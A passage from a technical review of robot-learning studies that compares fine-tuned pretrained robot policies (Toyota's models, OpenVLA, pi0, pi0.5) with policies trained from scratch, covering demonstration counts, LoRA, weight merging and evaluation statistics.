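The evidence from real robots is more limited. The team moved a task to a robot station missing from its fine-tuning data and, separately, introduced unfamiliar mugs, coasters and kiwis with varying amounts of clutter. The fine-tuned policies were significantly better than the single-task policies in two of five tests under these changes, compared with two of three under normal conditions. They also did better in the pooled results, but 50 attempts per test are too few to show whether their lead grew as it did in simulation.

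### Where fine-tuning lost

In each set of simulated conditions, the single-task policy was significantly better on one familiar task. Under normal conditions, that task was turning a cup upside down. The single-task policy succeeded 68.5% of the time and the fine-tuned policy 33.5%, with 490 demonstrations for each. The robot never left its starting position in 89 of the fine-tuned policy's 200 rollouts.

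The likely cause is idle time at the start of some demonstrations, a problem the Minecraft and NitroGen teams also had. The person was slow to start, or the control software was still loading. For fine-tuning and for single-task training in simulation, the team cut everything before the gripper had moved 5 cm or turned 15 degrees, but they left the idle time in the pretraining data. So the pretrained policy learned to wait at the start, and fine-tuning on clean recordings didn't always remove this behaviour.

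Idle stretches made up 11.7% of the simulated data and 3.3% of the real data, which may be why the real robots showed no such delays. In the 111 rollouts where the robot moved, the fine-tuned policy succeeded about 60% of the time, and the remaining gap to 68.5% could be chance. The robot started moving normally under changed lighting and colours, so the waiting seems to depend on the exact look of the scenes in which the policy learned it.

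Cleaning the pretraining data too made policies start moving promptly, but they unexpectedly did the wrong task more often. Without fine-tuning, they did worse than the single-task policy on six of the 16 tasks, compared with three or four (the paper gives both figures) for policies pretrained on uncleaned data. Barreiros and colleagues suspect that the idle stretches force the network to use the instruction, because they show scenes that could belong to several tasks. After fine-tuning, overall performance was similar with either kind of pretraining data, though the tasks with the worst delays improved a lot with clean data. The team had already chosen the uncleaned version for its main tests.

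Under changed conditions, the fine-tuned policy did worse than the single-task policy on one task, stacking plates from a rack on the table. The team reviewed the recordings and found no particular way in which the fine-tuned policy failed.

### Long new tasks, and partial credit

The tests most relevant to someone with a new task used tasks absent from pretraining. Three of these were short simulated tasks in familiar scenes, such as moving an avocado from a bowl to a bin. The fine-tuned policy was significantly better on two of the three under normal conditions and on all three under changed conditions.

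The others were much harder. On the real robots there were five:

- setting a breakfast tray (229 demonstrations);
- cleaning a litter box (260);
- clearing a kitchen counter (305);
- coring and slicing an apple, then wiping the knife and putting it away (496);
- fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel (533).

The apple task can take three minutes. Five more long tasks, with 392 demonstrations each, took place in a simulated kitchen that was also new to the pretrained policy.

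Many attempts at these tasks fail whichever policy is in control, so the share of complete successes gives little to compare. The team therefore also measured task completion, the share of a task's milestones that the robot reached:

$$\text{task completion} = \frac{\text{milestones reached}}{\text{milestones in the task}}$$

The breakfast task has 12 milestones, including opening the cabinet, placing the bowl on the tray and pouring the cereal. A robot that does everything except put the spoon on the tray has a task completion of 92%, while one that never opens the cabinet completes almost nothing. Both count equally as failures in the success rate.

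An idealised example shows how much information this loses. Suppose a task has 12 steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability 0.7 for one policy and 0.8 for another. The policies' success rates on the whole task are $0.7^{12} \approx 1.4\%$ and $0.8^{12} \approx 6.9\%$. In 50 attempts, the first would succeed about once and the second about three times, a difference that could easily be luck. Average task completion is 70% for the first and 80% for the second, and with 12 steps in each of the 50 attempts, that ten-point difference is about four times its standard error. Real steps depend on each other, since a robot can't pour cereal it has dropped, so the actual gain in precision is smaller.

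The table counts the long tasks on which the fine-tuned policy was significantly better than the single-task one:

| Setting | By success rate | By task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots, normal conditions | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Simulation, normal conditions | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Simulation, changed conditions | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The single-task policy did not have a significantly higher success rate on any of these tasks. It failed all 50 attempts to set the breakfast tray, while the fine-tuned policy sometimes succeeded. On the apple and bicycle wheel tasks, the fine-tuned policy always completed at least part of the job, while the single-task policy sometimes completed none of it.

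Task completion gives a dropped milk cup and a missing spoon the same weight. The designers also chose the milestones on the assumption that the robot would do the task in roughly the way they had in mind. On real robots, people mark each milestone by hand, and the second group of markers disagreed on 6% of the questions. Most importantly, the metric gives credit for partial progress, while a user wants the whole task done, such as a finished bicycle wheel. These results are therefore good evidence that pretraining helps a policy perform the individual steps, but much weaker evidence that the robot can be trusted with the whole job.

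### How many demonstrations pretraining saved

To see how the advantage depends on the amount of data, the team repeated the simulated kitchen tests with 15%, 50% and 100% of the demonstrations, or about 59, 196 and 392 per task. The fine-tuned policy had significantly higher task completion at all three sizes. Its success rate was higher only at 50% and 100%, because with 15% of the data both policies rarely finished a task.

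Interpolating between these points, Barreiros and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning needs less than 30% of the data, under about 118 demonstrations, to match a single-task policy trained on all 392. They summarise the saving as a factor of three to five. On the real breakfast task, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the recordings, about 34 demonstrations, had significantly higher task completion than the single-task policy trained on all 229. But this comparison covers only one task, and the single-task policy never finished it, so outperforming that policy is a weak test.

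The team then pretrained four policies on increasing amounts of data: a quarter of Toyota's own tasks, half of them, all of them, and all of them plus the recordings from other laboratories. With 15% of the task data, each increase in pretraining data significantly improved performance, and the policy trained from scratch came last. With all 392 demonstrations, adding the recordings from other laboratories no longer made a significant difference, although more of Toyota's own data still helped.

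Pretraining data and task data can therefore partly replace each other. A policy can learn what a grasp looks like from thousands of other tasks or from hundreds of demonstrations of the target task, so pretraining helps less once those demonstrations cover the grasp. Someone with 50 demonstrations should look for the model with the broadest pretraining, including data from robots unlike their own, while a smaller pretrained model is probably enough for someone with 400. Training from scratch never caught up with fine-tuning in these tests, though it can on a single narrow task.

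The formula from the opening section gives a rough estimate of how many tasks would justify the pretraining. Pretraining processed 48,000 batches of 2,560 examples, about 123 million in all. Training from scratch on a real task processed 32 million, and fine-tuning 9.6 million. The network is the same in each case, so the amount of computation is roughly proportional to these numbers. Fine-tuning saves about 22 million examples per task, so pretraining reduces total computation if there are at least six real tasks. With the shorter training runs in simulation, it takes 26. Both figures depend on how long Toyota chose to train its baseline.

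The time people spent recording demonstrations takes longer to recover. Toyota recorded 545 hours of the pretraining data itself. Using 34 breakfast demonstrations instead of 229 saves about five hours of recording, at a minute and a half per demonstration. Toyota would need over a hundred such tasks to recover its 545 hours, even without counting the 1,150 hours that other laboratories had already collected.

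### A scaling mistake and a single training run

After the tests were over, the team discovered a mistake in the pretraining. Robots move by different amounts, so the program rescales each number $x$ in the data before the network sees it:

$$y = 2\,\frac{x - x_{2\%}}{x_{98\%} - x_{2\%}} - 1$$

Here $x_{2\%}$ and $x_{98\%}$ are the values below which 2% and 98% of that source's data lie, so most results fall between −1 and 1. Because of a bug, the code sometimes used another source's values. Suppose movements range from −2 to 2 cm in one source and from −10 to 10 cm in another. A 2 cm movement from the first source should become 1, but with the second source's values it becomes 0.2. The network then learns to move a fifth as far as the expert did.

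Repeating all the real-world tests would have been too expensive, so the team pretrained a corrected policy and compared it with the faulty one, without fine-tuning, on the 16 familiar simulated tasks. The two performed about equally under normal conditions, but under changed conditions the corrected policy did better on four tasks and in the pooled results. The mistake probably made pretraining look somewhat less useful than it is, though the team did not check how the correction affects the fine-tuned policies. Barreiros and colleagues conclude that choices like the one behind this mistake often matter more than the network designs that papers set out to compare.

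A more basic gap is that the statistics describe particular trained networks. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and a second run on the same recordings gives a different policy. Barreiros and colleagues write the probability that a method succeeds as an average over the weights $w$ that training might produce:

$$p(\text{success}\mid\text{dataset}) = \int p_{\text{eval}}(\text{success}\mid w)\; p_{\text{train}}(w\mid\text{dataset})\,dw$$

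Two hundred rollouts measure the first factor well for one value of $w$, but they give no information about the second factor, the spread between training runs, which the team did not measure because of the expense. A significant result on one task therefore shows only that one trained network beat another, and retraining might change that result. This applies equally to the two tasks where fine-tuning did worse and to those where it did better.

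The pooled results are more reliable because each task had its own fine-tuning run and its own run from scratch, so lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel. However, the fine-tuned policies in the main tests all share one pretraining run. The steady improvement across the four pretraining datasets gives some reassurance that this run was not a fluke. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) describes a design that measures the variation between training runs. Its fine-tuning experiments train a policy three times on each set of demonstrations, which gives nine trained policies per method when they use random subsets of the recordings.

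### The 2026 follow-up

The same group has since tested what else to include in pretraining. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced the small network with a vision-language-action model and trained 89 versions of it, using about 4,000 hours of robot and human video data and 50 million image-text examples. They ran 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real rollouts.

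They also repeated the comparison with training from scratch on three new long tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task and 30 rollouts per policy on each. The tasks were packing a string bag, pouring ingredients into soup and putting away clean dishes, averaging 13 steps and 93 seconds. After fine-tuning, the best pretrained model reached 90.2% average task completion. Lin and colleagues report this as a 22.8% improvement over a model pretrained on Toyota's robot data alone and a 42.9% improvement over the single-task policy. If these are relative gains, the other two reached about 73% and 63%; if they are percentage points, 67% and 47%. The two weaker policies failed mostly from lack of precision, such as not getting the cap onto a bottle.

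These gains are larger than one might expect from the group's simulated tests. In those tests, the extra data made no significant difference on familiar tasks under normal conditions, but it helped with changed lighting and colours, new tasks and following instructions. As in the 2025 study, the extra data helped mostly in situations that the policy's own demonstrations did not cover well.

The follow-up also addresses the earlier policy's tendency to do the wrong task. A model trained only on robot data lost its vision-language network's original ability to produce language. Continuing to train on images and text preserved that ability, and the resulting model followed instructions much better. Without fine-tuning, the best model succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at eight simulated tasks that it had not trained on, although it had seen the objects and scenes before.

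Lin and colleagues also found the trade-off between pretraining and task data with a different kind of pretraining. They pretrained a model on video, mostly of people using their hands, from which a separate network had inferred a rough code for each movement. The pretraining helped when there was little data from the target robot, but the benefit shrank as they added more robot data and disappeared with the full dataset.

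## OpenVLA: how the fine-tuning method changes the result

Toyota's team varied the pretraining data and mostly kept the fine-tuning method fixed. Because OpenVLA's weights are public, researchers have been able to start from the same pretrained model and change only the fine-tuning method. On one set of simulated tasks, a new method raised the success rate from 76.5% to 97.1%, starting from the same pretrained weights and using the same demonstrations.

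OpenVLA has 7 billion weights. Its developers took Prismatic, a network already trained on images and text, and trained it further on 970,000 robot recordings from the Open X-Embodiment collection.

### OpenVLA against Diffusion Policy in 2024

In *OpenVLA* (2024), the developers recorded 10 to 150 demonstrations of each of seven tasks on Franka robot arms. They fine-tuned all of OpenVLA's weights on each task and trained Diffusion Policy from scratch on the same recordings. Each policy made 129 attempts, about a third of them in scenes with unfamiliar objects, positions or tablecloths.

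| Task | Demonstrations | Diffusion Policy | OpenVLA | Diffusion Policy, changed scene | OpenVLA, changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a carrot in a bowl | 50 | 90% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Pour corn into a pot | 50 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Turn a pot upright | 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Move the named object onto a plate | 150 | 25% | 75% | 8% | 58% |
| Knock the named object over | 70 | 33% | 75% | 17% | 83% |
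| Cover the named object with a towel | 45 | 17% | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| Sweep up three objects | 70 | 50% | 56% | 13% | 63% |

Diffusion Policy matched or beat OpenVLA on the first three tasks in familiar scenes, including the one with only 10 demonstrations. It did badly on the three tasks in which the instruction names one of several objects, even with 150 demonstrations. So the number of demonstrations doesn't explain the ranking. A policy trained from scratch can learn one fixed movement from very few demonstrations, but it struggles to learn which object an instruction refers to, even from many more. OpenVLA also did better in six of the seven changed scenes.

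Each percentage comes from 5 to 18 attempts, so the 20-point gap on the carrot task is a difference of two attempts. In the three tasks with a named object, a policy got half credit for touching the right object first, so OpenVLA may have finished fewer than half of its attempts at the towel task, where it scored 50%. Octo, an older pretrained policy with under 100 million weights, scored 92% on that task after fine-tuning.

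The developers also fine-tuned Prismatic directly, without first training it on the robot recordings. That version averaged 43% on the six table-top tasks, against 49% for Diffusion Policy and 67% for OpenVLA. Pretraining on images and text alone therefore did not beat training from scratch here, and OpenVLA's advantage came from the robot data.

### What mattered when data were scarce

The 2024 OpenVLA tests used one fine-tuning method and one training run per policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Effective Tuning Strategies for Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, 2024) tried several methods on a small version of Octo, using ten tasks from the simulated benchmark RLBench. They fine-tuned ten times for each setting and ran 25 attempts per task after each run, for a total of 2,500 attempts per setting. The table shows average success with their best method.

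| Demonstrations per task | Octo, fine-tuned | ACT, from scratch | Diffusion Policy, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.0% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 31.5% | 17.7% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 52.7% | 37.9% | 36.0% |
| 100 | 64.6% | 64.5% | 22.5% |

Fine-tuning led with 10 to 50 demonstrations, and ACT caught up at 100. The last figure for Diffusion Policy is probably a mistake, because all ten of its task scores are within 0.4 points of the scores that Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere for Octo with a diffusion output layer.

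Octo's lead over ACT depended on which output format Zhang and colleagues used when fine-tuning it. Octo had learned to output small movements of the gripper. When they kept this format, it succeeded 5.8% of the time with 20 demonstrations, a third of ACT's rate. When they switched to small changes in each joint angle, it succeeded 21.6% of the time, more often than ACT. The gripper movements often called for positions that the arm couldn't reach, a problem that joint changes avoid.

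The type of output layer and the choice of which weights to update also mattered about as much. With 20 demonstrations, a simple linear output layer reached 31.4% and a diffusion output layer 16.2%, although diffusion had worked better in Octo's own pretraining. Updating every weight gave 31.4%, while updating only the output layer gave 11.0%. The visual difference between real robots and the simulator seems to be one reason for this gap, because updating the image encoder along with the output layer raised the rate to 16.7%.

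Results also varied by chance between training runs. With 20 demonstrations, the average across tasks was 18.8% using each task's worst run and 49.2% using each task's best run. This variation, which Toyota's team did not measure, is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. For OpenVLA, it took 5 to 15 hours per task on eight A100 GPUs (40 to 120 GPU-hours). It needed 163 GB of memory, so the developers had to split the model across two GPUs.

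Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper alternative. It freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, $A$ and $B$ together contain 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Most of the memory saving comes from updating fewer weights, because training needs extra memory for each weight it updates.

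The OpenVLA developers compared LoRA with several ways of updating only part of the model, using 33 attempts each on two of their tasks:

| Part of OpenVLA that training updates | Share of weights | Memory | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 163 GB | 70% |
| LoRA corrections, rank 32 | 1.4% | 60 GB | 68% |
| Vision encoder, last layer and word embeddings | 13% | 64 GB | 62% |
| Everything except the vision encoder | 94% | 156 GB | 47% |
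| Last layer and word embeddings | 6% | 51 GB | 30% |

LoRA took 10 to 15 hours on a single A100. OpenVLA calls this an eightfold reduction in compute, which is right for the longest runs, but the reduction is closer to fourfold for the shortest.

Each of these success rates has a standard error of about seven points, so the test would usually fail to detect a true gap of 10 or 15 points and doesn't establish that LoRA is as good as full fine-tuning. A larger test in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie, 2026) gave a similar result. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on four assembly tasks, such as inserting bolts, with 200 demonstrations each. Across 80 attempts, full fine-tuning completed an average of 76% of the steps in a task, and LoRA with a rank of 32 completed 74%. Other ranks between 8 and 256 gave 65% to 72%, and none of these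 differences from full fine-tuning was statistically significant.

LoRA lowered the memory for weights and training statistics from 36.2 to 10.8 GiB, so Ferchau and colleagues could fine-tune on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB. But they applied LoRA only to the language and action parts and trained the whole vision encoder, so training still updated 15% of the weights. Applying LoRA to the vision encoder too lowered the score to 43%, and freezing the encoder lowered it to 14%. Training only the part that outputs actions did just as badly.

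The right rank probably depends on how unfamiliar the robot is. The OpenVLA tests showed no difference between ranks of 32 and 64. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) tested an arm missing from the pretraining data, using 480 demonstrations across four tasks. There, results depended strongly on the rank, and the model needed much larger ranks than language models usually do. Results also depend on which part of the model gets the LoRA weights. In simulated tests in *VLAFlow* (2026), 104 million LoRA weights in the action part gave 79% success, while 47 million in the vision-language part gave 96%.

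### The 2025 recipe, piece by piece

The original OpenVLA divides the range of each command into 256 steps and predicts one of them, as a language model predicts the next word. A one-armed robot needs seven numbers per action (three for position, three for rotation, one for the gripper), and OpenVLA produces them one after another. This makes it slow, at about four actions a second on an A100.

Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, kept the pretrained weights and changed the way the model produces actions during fine-tuning. They call the result OpenVLA-OFT, for "optimised fine-tuning". It uses LoRA with a rank of 32 and makes three main changes:

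1. **Parallel decoding.** The model receives seven blank placeholders and fills them all in during one pass through the network.
2. **Action chunks.** With more placeholders, the same pass can produce several actions. Kim and colleagues used chunks of eight. Producing eight actions one number at a time would have taken 56 passes.
3. **Continuous actions and an L1 loss.** A small added network outputs the commands directly as numbers, so nothing is rounded to one of 256 steps. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the predicted commands $\hat a$ and the expert's commands $a$, over the $K$ actions in a chunk and the $D$ numbers in each action:

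$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left|\hat a_{k,d} - a_{k,d}\right|$$

This is still behavioural cloning. An L1 loss pulls a prediction towards the median of the experts' commands, whereas squared error pulls it towards the mean. Suppose three experts in nearly the same situation moved the gripper 2, 2 and 8 cm. The best single prediction is 2 cm under L1 and 4 cm under squared error, a distance no expert chose. The L1 loss does not help when the experts split evenly between two routes, because every prediction between the two routes has the same loss.

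Kim and colleagues tested each change on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks and about 50 demonstrations per task. They evaluated each version on 500 attempts per group.

| Version | Average success | Success on long tasks | Actions per second | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OpenVLA fine-tuning | 76.5% | 53.7% | 4 | 0.24 s |
| + parallel decoding | – | – | 16 | 0.06 s |
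| + chunks of eight actions | 90.2% | 86.5% | 109 | 0.07 s |
| + continuous actions, L1 loss | 95.3% | 90.7% | 110 | 0.07 s |
| + wrist camera and joint positions | 97.1% | 94.5% | 71 | 0.11 s |

Chunks brought the largest gain, mostly on long tasks, where small errors have the most time to build up. Continuous actions added another five points without slowing the model. Kim and colleagues also tried diffusion in place of the L1 loss. It reached 95.4%, no better than L1, and its 50 passes per chunk cut the speed back to four actions a second. With two passes, it was faster but did worse on long tasks (85.7%).

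Kim and colleagues repeated the full recipe starting from Prismatic, without OpenVLA's robot pretraining, and average success fell from 97.1% to 91.9%. On this benchmark, robot pretraining therefore added about five points and the new fine-tuning method about 20. This affects how to interpret the earlier comparison with training from scratch, because Diffusion Policy had scored 72.4% on LIBERO, four points behind the original OpenVLA, and nobody improved it in a similar way before comparing it with the 2025 version. The researchers also reported the best of several saved copies of each policy, which slightly inflates the results.

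### Five policies on a two-armed robot

Kim and colleagues then tried the recipe on ALOHA, a two-armed robot that receives 25 commands a second, although OpenVLA had been pretrained only on one-armed robots. They compared the fine-tuned model with $\pi_0$ and RDT-1B, two newer VLAs pretrained on two-armed robots, and with Diffusion Policy and ACT trained from scratch. The table gives average task completion, not success rates.

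| Task | Demonstrations | Attempts | ACT | Diffusion Policy | RDT-1B | $\pi_0$ | OpenVLA-OFT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold shorts | 20 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fold a shirt | 30 | 10 | 94% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoop the named food into a bowl | 45 | 12 | 71% | 79% | 73% | 93% | 100% |
| Put the named vegetable in a pot | 300 | 24 | 24% | 31% | 44% | 42% | 51% |
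| Average | | | 72% | 78% | 78% | 84% | 88% |

Fine-tuning had no advantage on the two tasks with the fewest demonstrations. Diffusion Policy, trained from scratch on 20 and 30 demonstrations respectively, folded the shorts and the shirt perfectly. The shorts task was narrow, since the starting position varied by at most 3 cm in most attempts. Pretraining helped on the two tasks with a named object, as in the 2024 tests. In the vegetable task, half of the attempts also had unfamiliar bowls on the table, and no policy did the task reliably even with 300 demonstrations.

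The plus sign in OpenVLA-OFT+ stands for one more change, which Kim and colleagues made because the model was ignoring its instructions on this robot. A technique called FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) turns the instruction into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each of the vision encoder's features $F$:

$$\hat F = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

Here $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. Without this step, the policy reached for the right one of three objects a third of the time, no better than guessing. Its score on the scooping task fell from 100% to 35%, half of ACT's score. The team had first tried recording more demonstrations, which is why the vegetable task has 300, but this didn't help.

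Kim and colleagues suggest from these results that the fine-tuning technique can matter more than whether the pretraining data covers the robot. The evidence is modest, because OpenVLA-OFT+ led $\pi_0$ by an average of four points over only 56 attempts, and the team had adapted its own recipe to this robot but ran the competing methods with their recommended settings.

The recipe also needs more compute. OpenVLA-OFT+ trained on eight A100 or H100 processors for each task, while Diffusion Policy and ACT each needed one smaller processor. OpenVLA-OFT+ takes 0.32 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.09 for Diffusion Policy and 0.06 for ACT. Each chunk covers one second of movement, so a robot that waits for OpenVLA-OFT+ to predict the next one would stand still about a quarter of the time.

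### What fine-tuning erases

A pretrained policy uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on one new task can make it worse at the others. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in LIBERO by pretraining $\pi_0$ on 117 simulated tasks and then fine-tuning it on about 45 demonstrations of a new one. As fine-tuning continued, the policy got better at the new task and steadily worse at the old ones, and eventually it began to get worse at the new task too. A lower learning rate slowed the loss of old skills but also made the policy worse at variations of the new task.

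Someone who wants a robot to do a single task doesn't need the pretrained model's old skills, and can restore the original policy exactly by reloading its weights or removing the LoRA correction. Poor robustness on the new task is a problem for everyone. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned a version of $\pi_0$ for a real Franka arm on 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and 100 of putting a plate in a rack. The standard methods, including LoRA, scored 70% to 80% in the scene of the demonstrations, but averaged 30% to 50% with other objects, backgrounds or camera positions. The pretraining data covered 564 scenes, but the new skill benefited little from that variety.

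Fine-tuning may hide a model's old skills more than it erases them. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning two VLAs, $\pi_0$ and GR00T N1.5, on ten simulated tasks, one after another. Without any data from earlier tasks, success on those tasks later fell by about 70 points on average in one group of tasks. When the team kept 1,000 recorded moments from each earlier task, a fifth of the data, and mixed them into training, the drop was close to zero. Small policies trained from scratch still forgot a good deal with the same amount of old data. Even the VLAs trained without old data regained the lost skills after a few steps of further training.

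Robot training also damages what a VLA learned from the web. In the most extreme result, from *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training a vision-language model only on robot recordings cut its score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about pictures, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped producing answers at all, and the score is weak evidence about whether it could still recognise objects. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary image questions did not prevent the damage, although similar training worked in Toyota's 2026 follow-up. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes the evidence on whether web knowledge survives robot training as thin.

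### Merging the weights from before and after

Yadav and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called RETAIN. They fine-tune as usual and then average the old weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and the new ones $\theta_{\text{ft}}$:

$$\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.30 to 0.50 ends up at 0.40. The merged policy is the same size as the original and needs no further training. Averaging can work here because the two networks share a starting point, whereas averaging unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. Earlier work on image models suggests that networks with a shared starting point often lie on either side of a region of weights that all work well. Merging differs from stopping training early, because the weights follow a curved path during fine-tuning and the average lies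 off that path.

On the real robot, merged policies scored close to 80% on changed versions of the whiteboard task, about as well as in the original scene. They scored over 60% on the plate task. They also matched the pretrained policy on 44 tests of other skills, such as putting a marker in a cup. Merging worked best after training on a mixture of new demonstrations and pretraining data, which is possible only if the pretraining data is public.

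Merging only the language part of the model, and keeping the fine-tuned vision and action parts as they were, was also enough. This fits Ferchau and colleagues' finding that the vision encoder has to change a lot for a new robot. Merging after each of two tasks, first plates and then the whiteboard, produced one policy that did both tasks better than a policy trained the same way without merging.

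Merging can only restore abilities the pretrained policy had. As Yadav and colleagues increased the pretraining data from 20,000 recordings to 76,000 and then further, merging helped more in changed scenes each time. In LIBERO, where the pretrained policy had seen only 5,300 recordings, merging helped less than on the real robot.

The user also has to choose $\alpha$. Yadav and colleagues tried three values on the real robot, picked the one that worked best in a changed scene, and then tested it in two others. A value of 0.5 worked in most cases on the real robot, but the simulated tasks needed 0.7 to 0.9, and a value that kept the policy too close to the pretrained one reduced success to almost zero. A person with 50 demonstrations from one table would therefore have to set up at least one different scene and run the robot in it several times.

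Each real-world score is based on only 10 attempts per scene, with partial credit for steps such as picking up the eraser. The merged policies also failed differently from the others, tending to get partway through a task and then either repeat an imprecise grasp until time ran out or drop the eraser on the board instead of wiping with it.

A more selective form of merging may reduce the guesswork. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) divided the difference between a vision-language model and its robot-trained version into components, and learned from data how much of each to keep. The merged model did well both at predicting actions and at vision-language tasks, but the Quake experiments showed that predicting recorded actions well does not ensure that a model can complete a task.

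## A low-cost robot arm given 12 to 200 demonstrations

Kim and colleagues' two-armed robot learned to fold shorts from 20 demonstrations without any pretraining, while Toyota's fine-tuned policies still outperformed those trained from scratch on long tasks, even with all 392 demonstrations. Because the tasks are so different, these results don't show how many demonstrations a policy trained from scratch needs to catch up with a fine-tuned one. Cowling (2026) investigated this in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* by training four policies on growing subsets of recordings of a single task.

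The robot was an SO-101, an open-source arm with five joints and a gripper, built mostly from 3D-printed parts and hobby-grade motors. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which compares seven policies on arms of this type, gives a price of about $150 for the arm and $359 for a station with three cameras and a small computer.

The task was to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations of about 17 seconds each. Cowling set 25 aside and arranged the rest into sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing all the smaller ones. ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained from scratch, apart from an image encoder pretrained on labelled photographs. SmolVLA, with about 450 million weights, and $\pi_{0.5}$, with 4.1 billion, were pretrained VLAs. Fine-tuning updated only their action experts, the part of the network that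 produces the robot's commands.

Cowling trained two to four copies of each policy on each set, varying the random seed or a minor training setting. Each copy then made at least ten attempts on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The table shows successes out of attempts.

| Demonstrations | ACT, from scratch | Diffusion Policy, from scratch | SmolVLA, fine-tuned | $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
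| 12 | 1/40 (3%) | 0/20 (0%) | 2/40 (5%) | 16/40 (40%) |
| 25 | 11/40 (28%) | 6/20 (30%) | 4/40 (10%) | 28/40 (70%) |
| 50 | 18/40 (45%) | 25/50 (50%) | 21/40 (53%) | 27/40 (68%) |
| 100 | 37/40 (93%) | 6/30 (20%) | 14/40 (35%) | 30/40 (75%) |
| 200 | 35/40 (88%) | 12/30 (40%) | 15/40 (38%) | 29/40 (73%) |

The wrist-camera recordings explain much of the difference between ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$. With 12 demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ got its gripper around the ball in 27 of 40 attempts and ACT in 6 of 60, though ACT's total includes some attempts on ten extra arrangements. ACT always moved but usually closed the gripper on empty space. Twelve demonstrations show only 12 ball positions, and a policy without robot pretraining has to learn from those how a green patch's position in an image relates to the arm's position.

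ACT reached the ball in 36 of 60 attempts with 25 demonstrations and 47 of 60 with 50, but often lost its grip. With 100 or more, it reached the ball in all but one of 120 attempts and rarely dropped it. $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the ball almost every time with 25 demonstrations, but about a quarter of its attempts failed because the ball slipped out or the arm knocked it away. Adding more demonstrations barely changed this failure rate.

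### Where the two curves cross

$\pi_{0.5}$ scored 23 points higher than ACT with 50 demonstrations and 18 points lower with 100. Linear interpolation between these gaps suggests the two would score equally at about 78 demonstrations, or 22 minutes of recorded movement.

The lead of $\pi_{0.5}$ at 12 and 25 demonstrations is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. ACT's later lead is less certain, because 40 attempts per policy are only enough to detect gaps of about 25 points. In the combined results for 100 and 200 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 72 of 80 attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 59. This 16-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors if the attempts are independent, so ACT was probably better than $\pi_{0.5}$ as Cowling trained and tested them.

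That doesn't mean that ACT is better in general with 100 demonstrations, because $\pi_{0.5}$ may have trained for too short a time. Cowling used the same number of training steps for every set, so the larger the set, the less often the policy saw each frame:

$$\text{passes over the data} = \frac{\text{training steps} \times \text{examples per step}}{\text{frames in the set}}$$

The full set has 102,792 frames. ACT trained for 100,000 steps of 8 examples, or about eight passes through the set. $\pi_{0.5}$ trained for 6,000 steps of 32 examples, or about two passes. Cowling had cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s training from the software's usual 30,000 steps to save time, relying on a pilot run in which the training loss stopped improving early. That pilot used a different fine-tuning method, which later failed on the robot. The pretrained policy may therefore have had too little training here, whereas in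 the Minecraft and NitroGen experiments the policy trained from scratch may have had too little.

Lighting may also have put $\pi_{0.5}$ at a disadvantage. The operator recorded the demonstrations at about 500 lux, a unit of brightness, but tested ACT at a median of 313 lux and $\pi_{0.5}$ at a median of 169 lux. Cowling did not measure the effect of dimmer light on $\pi_{0.5}$.

### Two ways to fine-tune the same model

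Cowling first fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ with low-rank adapters (LoRA), using the software's default settings. These policies succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts across all five sets. The arm moved every time, but the gripper reached the ball in only 39 attempts. Cowling then trained the whole action expert instead, with the same data, learning rate and number of steps, and the policies succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts. This increase of 61 percentage points is larger than the difference in success rate between 12 and 200 demonstrations for any policy except ACT.

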